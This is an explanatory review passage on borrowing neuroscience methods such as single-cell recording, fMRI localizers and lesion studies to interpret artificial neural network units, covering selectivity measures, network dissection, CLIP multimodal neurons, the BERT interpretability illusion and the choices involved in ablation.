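# Neuroscience methods applied to artificial neural networks: recording, localizing and lesioning units

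## What do neuroscientists measure, and what is there to measure in an artificial network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets most of the numbers that govern this arithmetic. It adjusts millions or billions of them until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the finished program can read every number in it, but it is usually hard to explain how the program produces its outputs.

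Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with brains for longer, so some researchers who study artificial networks borrow their methods. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) discusses two of these methods for both kinds of network: working out which inputs a single neuron responds to, and silencing neurons to see how the output changes. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) also includes functional localization, which brain-imaging researchers use to find the regions that serve a given ability. What experimenters can and cannot measure in a living brain shaped all of these methods.

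### Recording from single cells

A nerve cell, or neuron, signals to other cells by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A fine metal electrode close to the cell picks up the spikes, and the experimenter counts them while changing what the animal sees, hears or does. The number of spikes per second is the cell's firing rate.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did the classic experiments on the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that receives signals from the eyes. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cells did not respond when the two men showed a cat round spots of light and dark. Then in 1958, hours into recording from one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument, and the cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the edge of the slide, which had accidentally cast a faint straight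 line onto the cat's retina.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of white light onto a screen in front of each animal. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell responds to light in a small area of the visual field, called its receptive field, which is divided into excitatory strips, where light raises the firing rate, and inhibitory strips, where light lowers it. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light that covered an excitatory strip without touching its neighbours. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. Lighting the whole receptive field had almost no effect, because excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled.

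A plot of the firing rate against the angle of the slit peaks at one orientation and falls away on both sides. A plot of a cell's response against some property of the stimulus is called a tuning curve. The response is usually an average over repeated trials, as *Integrated open-source software for multiscale electrophysiology* describes, since a cell rarely fires exactly the same way twice. A cell with a narrow peak has high selectivity, meaning it responds much more strongly to one kind of input than to others.

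A tuning curve only covers the property that the experimenter varied. One of the other 70 cells in the 1962 series, the "complex" ones, did not respond to round spots of any size, and an experimenter who used only round spots would have dismissed it as unresponsive. Hubel and Wiesel tried many shapes and found that it fired to a horizontal slit, almost regardless of the slit's exact position within the receptive field.

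Selectivity can be stranger deeper in the brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes to find where their seizures began. This region includes the hippocampus and matters for forming memories. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made any cell respond, then showed three to eight different versions of each in a second session.

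One cell fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to almost none of the other 80 pictures, and was nearly silent the rest of the time. It did not fire in response to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". These have no shape or colour in common, so the cell's response seems to depend on who the person is. Neuroscientists now call such cells concept cells.

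The electrodes yielded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells whose spikes the researchers could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. To test whether a response followed the person or thing pictured, Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well the spikes separated, say, the seven Aniston photographs from all the other pictures, then repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures. Fifty-one signals passed the test by doing better on the real set than on every random one.

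The paper argues against the idea that the brain has one cell per concept. Some of the 51 cells responded to two different people or things, and the patients saw only a tiny sample of what they knew. If each cell responded to just one of the many thousands of things a person can recognise, the researchers would have needed extraordinary luck to find that thing among ninety-odd pictures. Each cell probably responds to several things, most of which the researchers never showed.

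### What a brain scan measures

Electrodes need surgery and reach very few cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain from outside the skull, but in less detail. When the neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in oxygen level. This blood response is slow. It peaks about 4 to 5 seconds after the neural event, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and by then a reader has read a dozen words or more.

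The scan is also coarse in space. Its smallest element is the voxel, a block of tissue whose combined signal makes up one data point. In one widely used language study, described below, each voxel measured 3.1 by 3.1 by 4 millimetres. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us* estimates that a voxel can hold a million or so brain cells. The scan records a single number for all of them, even if half fire more and half fire less.

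A stronger fMRI signal also does not always mean more firing. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes recordings in monkeys that combined electrodes with a scanner. In some cases the blood response stayed just as strong after the cells had stopped firing. Logothetis concludes that the signal reflects an area's input and internal processing more than its output, and that it can fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. A more recent paper, *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reports that in about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction from what the standard interpretation predicts. (BOLD, or blood-oxygen-level-dependent, is the technical name of the signal.) So an fMRI map is good evidence that something in a region differs between two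 tasks, but much weaker evidence about what the cells there are doing.

### Contrasts and localizers

A person reading a sentence in a scanner sees and recognises letters, tries to stay alert, and understands the sentence. To isolate the understanding, researchers measure the signal during a second task that involves everything except understanding, and subtract it from the signal during reading.

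*New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) compares responses to sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", with responses to a control condition of pronounceable nonword strings, such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". Readers see letters and sound them out in both conditions, but only the sentences have word meanings to look up and a structure to work out. Voxels that respond more to the sentences may therefore play a role in understanding language.

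Subtracting one condition from another leaves every difference between them, including unintended ones. Sentences are more interesting than nonwords, so the extra signal might come from people paying more attention. Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with new sentences and a memory task, in which people judged after each string whether a given item had appeared in it. Nonwords are harder to remember, so they demanded more attention in this task. The activations looked much the same as before, which counts against the attention explanation. In a third experiment, a new group both read the materials and heard them spoken, and the regions again responded more to sentences.

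The other half of their method is deciding where to look, because the location of language tissue varies between people. Researchers had usually aligned everyone's brain to a common template and tested each location across the whole group. Among 25 participants, no voxel responded significantly to sentences in more than 18. Averaging at a fixed location therefore mixes one person's language tissue with another person's tissue for something else, so a region that is highly selective in each individual can look unselective in the group.

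So Fedorenko and colleagues defined the regions separately in each person. They overlaid the 25 individual maps and used an algorithm to divide the overlap into 180 patches, each around a local peak. They kept the 16 patches in which at least 20 people had some active voxels. Each person's region consisted of the voxels within a patch that had responded in that person. They kept 13 of these 16 regions after further checks. A functional localizer is a contrast used in this way, to pick out the voxels that respond more to a target condition than to a matched control.

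Selecting voxels or units on one set of data and measuring their responses on another matters as much for artificial networks as for brains. The researchers set aside the first run of each scan, defined the regions on the remaining runs, and measured the regions' responses on the first run. If someone picks the hundred highest-scoring of ten thousand noisy voxels, some will be there by chance, and the group will look selective in the same data even if no voxel has a real preference. Only a real preference will carry over to new data.

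A shorter version of the method is still in use. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, showed 24 adults strings of twelve words or nonwords, one item at a time. Within each patch, they selected the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values. A t-value is the difference between two average responses divided by the uncertainty in that difference. At 200 milliseconds per word, a single run of three and a half minutes found the language areas more effectively than the older, slower version. Because a top-10% rule selects some voxels in any brain, researchers need the responses in separate data to tell whether those voxels have anything to do with language.

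### Three networks in the human brain

Localizers of this kind have helped neuroscientists map several networks, or sets of brain regions that work together. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) later looked for counterparts to three of these networks in large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots.

The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. It responds strongly to sentences, whether people read or hear them, and only weakly to nonwords, and it plays little part in processing music or arithmetic. Tuckute and colleagues point out that researchers can find much the same regions without comparing sentences with nonwords, by grouping voxels whose signals rise and fall together, even in people who are resting.

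The Multiple Demand network includes frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain, and it responds more strongly to harder tasks, almost regardless of the task. Its localizer contrasts a hard version of a task with an easy one. In the version that Tuckute and colleagues used, people remember where squares flash in a three-by-four grid, with eight positions in the hard condition and four in the easy one. Researchers link the network to working memory, attention and fluid intelligence. Programmers also seem to rely mainly on this network when they read code (*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*).

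The Theory of Mind network supports reasoning about what people believe, want or intend. Its main regions are the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, on both sides of the brain, and parts of the midline. The localizer described in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* contrasts short stories about false beliefs with short stories about false physical representations, such as an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of a representation that no longer matches the world, but that representation is in someone's mind only in the false-belief stories.

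### Why lesions add something that recordings cannot

The measurements described so far are all correlations. A cell fires when Jennifer Aniston appears, and a voxel's signal rises when a sentence appears, but this doesn't show that either one contributes to recognizing the face or understanding the sentence. A speedometer's reading also rises with a car's speed, yet removing the speedometer doesn't slow the car.

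Concept cells, for example, respond to pictures, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. The cells therefore probably don't contribute to seeing, and the researchers suggest that they contribute to memory. Rey, Gori and colleagues, from the same group, make a similar case in a later paper, *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*. They argue that cells in this region tend not to represent sensory detail, which could be an advantage for storing memories.

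To find out whether an ability depends on a brain region, neuroscientists have to see what happens without that region. In people, the evidence comes from strokes, injuries and operations. If damage to a region impairs an ability, the ability needed that region or something else that was damaged along with it. AlKhamissi and colleagues summarise findings on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. When the damage stays within the language areas, people have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason, and understand what others are thinking.

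This pattern, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, is called a single dissociation. It does not prove that the damaged region is specific to the impaired ability. Suppose a patient's score on a language test drops from 95 to 50 while the arithmetic score stays at 95. The region may serve language in particular, or both tests may draw on a common resource that the language test needs more of, so that any mild damage would lower the language score first.

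In a double dissociation, damage to region A might impair language but spare arithmetic, while damage to region B impairs arithmetic but spares language. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, because language would have to be the harder test in one case and the easier one in the other. In a well-known example from vision, some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and others have the reverse problem. Tuckute and colleagues mention that this finding helped to motivate the faces-versus-objects localizer in brain imaging. A double dissociation shows that the two abilities do not depend on all the same parts in the same way, but it does not prove that each region does only one job.

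Natural lesions are poorly controlled experiments. A stroke destroys whatever tissue loses its blood supply, and the patient may partly recover by relying on other tissue. Silencing a chosen neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, as Barrett and colleagues observe, although methods that control cells with light may change that. Silencing a unit in an artificial network takes only a line or two of code.

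### The parts of an artificial network

The basic element of an artificial network is the unit: one number in the network's internal state. In the simplest case the network computes this number by multiplying each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adding up the results together with a constant (the bias), and replacing the total by zero if it is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

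Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the bias, and $a$ is the unit's activation. The last step, which turns negative totals into zero, is a nonlinearity. Networks use several kinds of nonlinearity. Without one, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

A simple example is a unit whose inputs are the nine pixels of a three-by-three square, where a lit pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. The weights are 1 for the three pixels in the middle column and −0.5 for the six on either side, and the bias is −0.5. A vertical bar down the middle gives an activation of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A horizontal bar across the middle lights one central pixel and two side pixels, so the total is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the activation is 0. A diagonal bar gives the same result. With all nine pixels lit, the total is 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the activation is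 again 0. The unit is a crude version of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cell, with an excitatory strip, inhibitory flanks, a tuning curve that peaks at vertical, and no response to diffuse light.

A layer is a set of units that the network computes at the same stage, usually from the activations of the previous layer. The weights are a little like the strengths of the connections between neurons. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The network computes new activations for every input, and these are a little like firing rates. To "record" from an artificial network, researchers feed it inputs and store the activations.

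Most current language models have a design called the transformer, and here there is more than one thing to call a unit. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each token. In Llama-3-8B, a model from the company Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. It passes through a series of blocks, 32 in this model, and each block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each reads it and adds something to it:

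$$r' = r + \text{Attention}(r), \qquad r'' = r' + \text{MLP}(r')$$

The formulas leave out a rescaling step. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. Inside the MLP, the model computes a longer list of weighted sums from the stream, applies a nonlinearity to each, and combines the results into 4,096 numbers to add back to the stream. The values just after the nonlinearity are the MLP neurons, the closest thing in a transformer to the bar detector above.

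Researchers study both MLP neurons and entries of the residual stream, and the choice affects what a finding means. An MLP neuron has its own incoming weights and nonlinearity, whereas an entry of the residual stream is only the sum of what earlier parts of the model have added at that position. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the residual stream entries at the end of every block, which makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units for Llama-3-8B. They counted the same entry after block 10 and after block 11 as two units, although the later value is just the earlier one plus whatever block 11 contributed. Every unit also has a separate activation for each token, so a twelve-word sentence produces at least twelve values per unit, and the researcher has to decide whether to use the last, the average or something else.

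Researchers have much fuller access to an artificial network than to a brain. Hubel and Wiesel recorded their 303 cells in 45 passes of an electrode. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers can record the activation of every unit in an artificial network for any input, see all its connections, intervene exactly, and examine its full training history. They add that it has still proved hard to understand how these networks work.

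### Ablation, and what the borrowed methods assume

Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher removes a unit's contribution while the network runs, leaves everything else in place, and repeats the test to see how much worse the network does. Researchers commonly set the unit's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input. These methods can give different results. If a unit's activation is normally near 5 and varies by only a few tenths, setting it to zero removes its information but also gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. Setting it to the average removes the variation and keeps the usual level. Researchers generally compare the damage with that from ablating an equal number of randomly chosen units, since any large enough ablation may make a network do worse. Unlike a stroke, an ablation is reversible,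 so the researcher can run the same network with and without the unit on exactly the same inputs.

In practice, the objects and methods of the two fields correspond only loosely. A recorded cell is matched to a unit, a voxel or brain region to a set of units, and a lesion to an ablation. But AlKhamissi and colleagues take a test that brain researchers apply to voxels, each containing a million cells, and apply it to single entries of the residual stream, each of which is one number. Brains and transformers also differ in other ways, some of which affect how a result should be interpreted.

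The correspondence is therefore an assumption, but experiments can test it. If it holds for language, removing the units that respond most strongly to sentences should harm a model's language far more than removing the same number of random units, and should leave the model's other abilities mostly intact.

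## How is a single artificial unit recorded, and what do its responses show?

To record from an artificial unit, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, stores the unit's activation on each input, and summarises the activations. A trained network normally produces the same activation every time it receives the same input, so the researcher doesn't need the repeated trials that a noisy nerve cell requires. The activations then vary only because the inputs differ, so the summary depends heavily on which inputs the researcher chose.

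In many networks, a unit has more than one activation per input. In a transformer, each unit has one activation for every token. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, applies the same small detector at every position in the image, so each unit produces a grid of activations called an activation map. Researchers who want a single number per image usually average the map.

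### Measuring selectivity

Suppose the inputs are photographs of ten kinds of object, and the researcher wants to know how strongly a unit prefers one kind to the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience for this purpose. They averaged the unit's activation over the test images of each class, then compared the highest class average, $\mu_{max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

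$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

If a unit's average activation is 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else, its class selectivity index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. An index of 0 means the unit has the same average activation for every class, and an index of 1 means it is active for only one class.

The index can be misleading. A unit that averages 0.9 on both cats and dogs and 0 on the other eight classes also scores 0.8, because its mean over the nine classes other than cats is 0.1, even though its average is the same for cats and dogs. As Morcos and colleagues point out, a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. The index also assumes that activations are never negative. Entries of the residual stream are often negative, and class averages of 0.5 and −0.3 would give a meaningless index of 4.

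Another weakness is that the index uses only averages. An alternative, d-prime, also takes into account how much the activations vary within each condition:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations in the two conditions, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. With averages of 0.9 and 0.1, d-prime is 4 if both standard deviations are 0.2, but only 1 if both are 0.8. If the activations follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages sorts about 98% of the images correctly in the first case and about 69% in the second. The t-value from the brain-imaging studies has a similar numerator but, unlike d-prime, it grows as the researcher adds inputs, so a tiny difference can produce a large t-value.

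Some researchers ignore the size of the activations and use only their order. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct sixty statements from a personality questionnaire, each about one of five traits. They recorded every unit in the MLP blocks at the last token, just before the nonlinearity, and for each unit ranked the statements by activation. They scored each ranking by Average Precision, which is close to 1 when the statements about one trait fill the top of the ranking. For each trait, they selected the 1,000 highest-scoring units, most of which were in the middle layers. The model has more than 450,000 such units, so some will score highly by chance.

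### Naming a unit

All of these scores require the researcher to have a concept in mind already. To get a first idea of what a unit responds to, researchers usually sort a large dataset by the unit's activation and look at the top ten or twenty inputs, called its top-activating examples. If they all show dogs, the researcher calls it a dog unit. A related technique, feature visualization, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, which produces a synthetic picture of what excites the unit most.

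Both techniques rely on a person to spot the pattern. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step for convolutional networks. They assembled a collection of images in which people had already labelled more than a thousand concepts, most of them pixel by pixel: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, enlarged its activation map to the size of the picture, and marked the region above that level. They then measured how well the marked region $M$ matched the region $L$ that people had labelled with a given concept, adding up pixels over the whole dataset:

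$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

This ratio is the intersection over union. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the "lamp" label covers 200, and 60 pixels are in both regions, the union is 240 pixels and the score is 60/240 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and named it after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is lenient, since a unit that marks 100 pixels reaches 0.04 with only 10 of them inside a concept's 160-pixel region. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

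In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the first layers mostly contained detectors for colours and textures, and the fifth contained more detectors for objects and parts. Deeper networks had a larger number of distinct detectors, and networks trained to classify places had more than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

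Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of units match human concepts as well as single units do. They rotated the space of activations in AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaced its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry the same information, because a later layer could undo the rotation, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did.

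The names given to units are less reliable. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels of units that raters had found interpretable. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people in the fifth layer, but 37% and 82% in the first. The algorithm labeled one unit "crosswalk", while a person labeled it "horizontal lines". The method can only choose from the concepts in its dataset, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of those concepts matched any unit. The paper also argues that an overlap score doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to process the concept.

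### The sentiment neuron

In a famous early example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network only to predict the text of more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels for which reviews were positive. A recurrent network is an older design that processes text one step at a time, here one byte (roughly a character), and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. The units in this study are the 4,096 entries in that list.

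The researchers then trained a simple classifier, of a kind that favours relying on few units, to predict a review's sentiment from the 4,096 activations at the end of the review. One unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its activations formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

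Radford and colleagues' comparison shows that the other units add little to what this unit provides. It doesn't quite establish their conclusion that this unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, because some of the others could hold copies of the same information. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network wrote mostly favourable reviews when the value was 1 and mostly unfavourable ones when it was −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews still contained positive sentences. This shows that the unit influences what the network writes, but not that the network needs it, which ablation could test.

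### Multimodal neurons and concept cells

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units that resemble the concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model whose image network and text network were trained together to match internet pictures with their captions. The units are in the last convolutional layer of the image network. One responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a face unit in an older image classifier didn't respond significantly to drawn faces or text.

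To examine a unit for Donald Trump more closely, the researchers labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly (over 30 standard deviations) were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

Concept cells also respond to associated people. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell in a patient's hippocampus that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films.

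CLIP's units differ from concept cells in at least two ways. The Oprah Winfrey cell responded to speech, but CLIP's image network can only process pictures, including pictures of words. Its units also have no activation until someone supplies an image, whereas concept cells can fire when nothing is on the screen. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 signals from single cells or small clusters in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name. The patients learned a story that linked the pictures, then recalled them in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their own picture appeared than before other pictures, so the patient's memory was enough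 to activate them.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga also describe experiments in which concept cells began to respond to a second person or thing soon after the patient learned to associate it with the first. CLIP's units can't learn in this way because its weights stay fixed after training. One recent study argues that some concept cells respond to visual similarity between faces rather than to identity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study showed each picture only once, used a weak criterion for a response, and found responses too late to be part of visual perception.

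Goh and colleagues worry that the name "concept neurons" encourages people to read too much into such units, and prefer to compare them to topics. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units, rather than a separate unit for each person. In a sample of 50 units, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. OpenAI says CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but its researchers couldn't find a San Francisco unit.

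A comparison at the level of whole brain regions gave only modest support for the analogy. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) used brain scans of five people looking at 50 pictures to check whether pictures that produced similar activity in the hippocampus also produced similar activations in various networks. As a group, models trained on both pictures and text matched the hippocampus better than purely visual or purely linguistic ones. But CLIP alone was not significantly better than a comparable visual network, and the researchers used only the 30 most responsive voxels because the region as a whole gave no reliable signal.

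### The interpretability illusion

A clear pattern among a unit's top examples does not necessarily reveal what the unit represents, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special marker at the start of the text. Researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the sentence. The 768 numbers are the study's "neurons", though they are closer to entries of the residual stream than to MLP neurons.

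The examples that most activate a unit can change with the dataset, even when the model and the unit stay the same. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. The Quora results alone would suggest that the neuron is a unit for song titles.

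Other neurons behaved similarly to neuron 221. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random mixtures of the 768 entries produced patterns just as often as single entries did.

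Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be near one another and have something in common, whether or not the direction itself means anything. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.

The researchers did find some directions with a stable meaning. They divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still well above chance for four datasets together. Most of what a unit seems to respond to in one dataset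 therefore doesn't carry over to the others.

The result for random mixtures differs from that of network dissection, in which mixing the units destroyed most of the matches. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different kinds of unit and different criteria. Each AlexNet unit has its own nonlinearity, which encourages useful features to align with single units, while BERT's final entries lack this property. Bau and colleagues also accepted only concepts from a fixed list, whereas the annotators of BERT could report any pattern they saw. A finding about one kind of unit in one network may therefore not hold for another.

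Later work has tried to avoid the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied MLP neurons that promote one next word, using text from many sources. Each set of top examples came from at least two of them, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper leaves open what these neurons do at lower activations.

### The rest of a unit's range

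Even with a perfectly varied dataset, a unit's top examples would leave out its weaker activations. Ten examples out of 200,000 sentences are 0.005% of the data. The unit is active to some degree on many of the other sentences, and later layers receive those activations too.

Goh and colleagues collected more than 400 images that activated a CLIP unit for part of Africa to different degrees, and labelled them without knowing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly related to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have described the unit as a detector of national symbols and missed its more frequent response to ethnicity.

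Synthetic images can mislead even more. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a unit that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. An algorithm that searches for the unit's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all such noise, even though no real noise image looks like that. They warn that such pictures encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's general behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is typical of the network, but each of these assumptions needs its own test.

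### Automated and calibrated descriptions

Language models have too many units for people to inspect one by one, so some researchers have a second language model describe them. This model reads passages that activate a unit and proposes what the passages have in common. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) objects that this makes the process a black box again, because the description is based on the second model's prediction rather than directly on the activations.

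Researchers can still test such a description by giving it to a model that hasn't seen the activations, asking the model to predict the unit's activation on new text, and comparing the predictions with the real values. The result depends on which text they choose. If the new passages come from the same dataset, the song-title description of neuron 221 could pass, and if they include only strong activations, the test doesn't cover the rest of the range. A short description may also be the wrong format for most units. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) report in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* that only a small fraction of units respond to a single concept, a finding that many researchers explain by superposition.

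*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses the dependence on the dataset by specifying the inputs in advance and measuring how much the result changes with them. It uses OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for programming with 147,456 MLP neurons. The concepts are elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction.

For each element, a program generates one set of prompts in which the element does its normal job, and another in which the same word appears without that job, for example "for" inside a comment. The surrounding code varies at rates measured in about 250,000 real Python files. A separate set of ordinary code shows how much each neuron normally varies at similar positions. In simplified form, a neuron's score is

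$$\frac{\text{mean with the element} - \text{mean with the word alone}}{\text{the neuron's usual spread}}$$

If a neuron averages 4.5 on real loops and 3.5 on the word alone, and its usual spread is 0.5, its score is 2. This score resembles d-prime, except that the spread is measured on ordinary code rather than on the two conditions. The list of scores for all the neurons is the element's calibrated concept profile.

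Wilam generated the two sets twice for every element, with different surrounding code each time. The two profiles were nearly identical, with a median similarity of 0.986 (1 means the same pattern). In copies of the network with random weights, the similarity was only about 0.71. In a subset of 31 elements, the real profiles were at least seven times larger than almost all the profiles obtained after shuffling the labels of the two sets.

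But the profiles depended on the choice of inputs. When Wilam changed the proportions of different kinds of surrounding code, the typical profile shifted more than twice as much as when the prompts were regenerated. Defining a neuron's usual spread differently also changed which neurons ranked highest. These are milder forms of the problem with neuron 221, and here the size of the effect is known.

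The profiles also show that a name like "the 'for' neurons" can be too broad. Python uses "for" both in loops and in comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. The top 5% of neurons for the two uses overlapped by about 25%, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% when Wilam repeated the measurement for loops. Recording only one use would have given a repeatable but incomplete answer. The method can't discover concepts the researcher hasn't thought of, and Wilam has not yet repeated the study on a second model.

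## Does damage to a selective unit damage the ability it seems to serve?

A unit's selectivity describes when the unit is active, but the network's output may not depend on that unit, because later layers may ignore it or get the same information from other units. Ablation directly tests whether the output depends on the unit, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it, depending on what they replaced the unit's activity with, what kind of damage they measured, and whether they removed one unit or many.

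### What to put in the unit's place

The three usual replacements for a unit's activation (zero, its average, and its value on another input) rest on different assumptions. Setting a unit to zero assumes that zero represents the absence of a signal. This is often reasonable for a unit whose nonlinearity turns negative totals into zero, since such a unit already outputs zero on many inputs. It is less reasonable for an entry of the residual stream or the output of a whole layer, which may never be zero in normal use. If the network then performs badly, the unusual value may be the cause, rather than the missing information.

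The average can be a strange value too. If a unit is at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the tenth, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They therefore used zero in their main experiments. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that averages did slightly less damage than zeros in a few of their simpler networks, so neither choice is safer in general.

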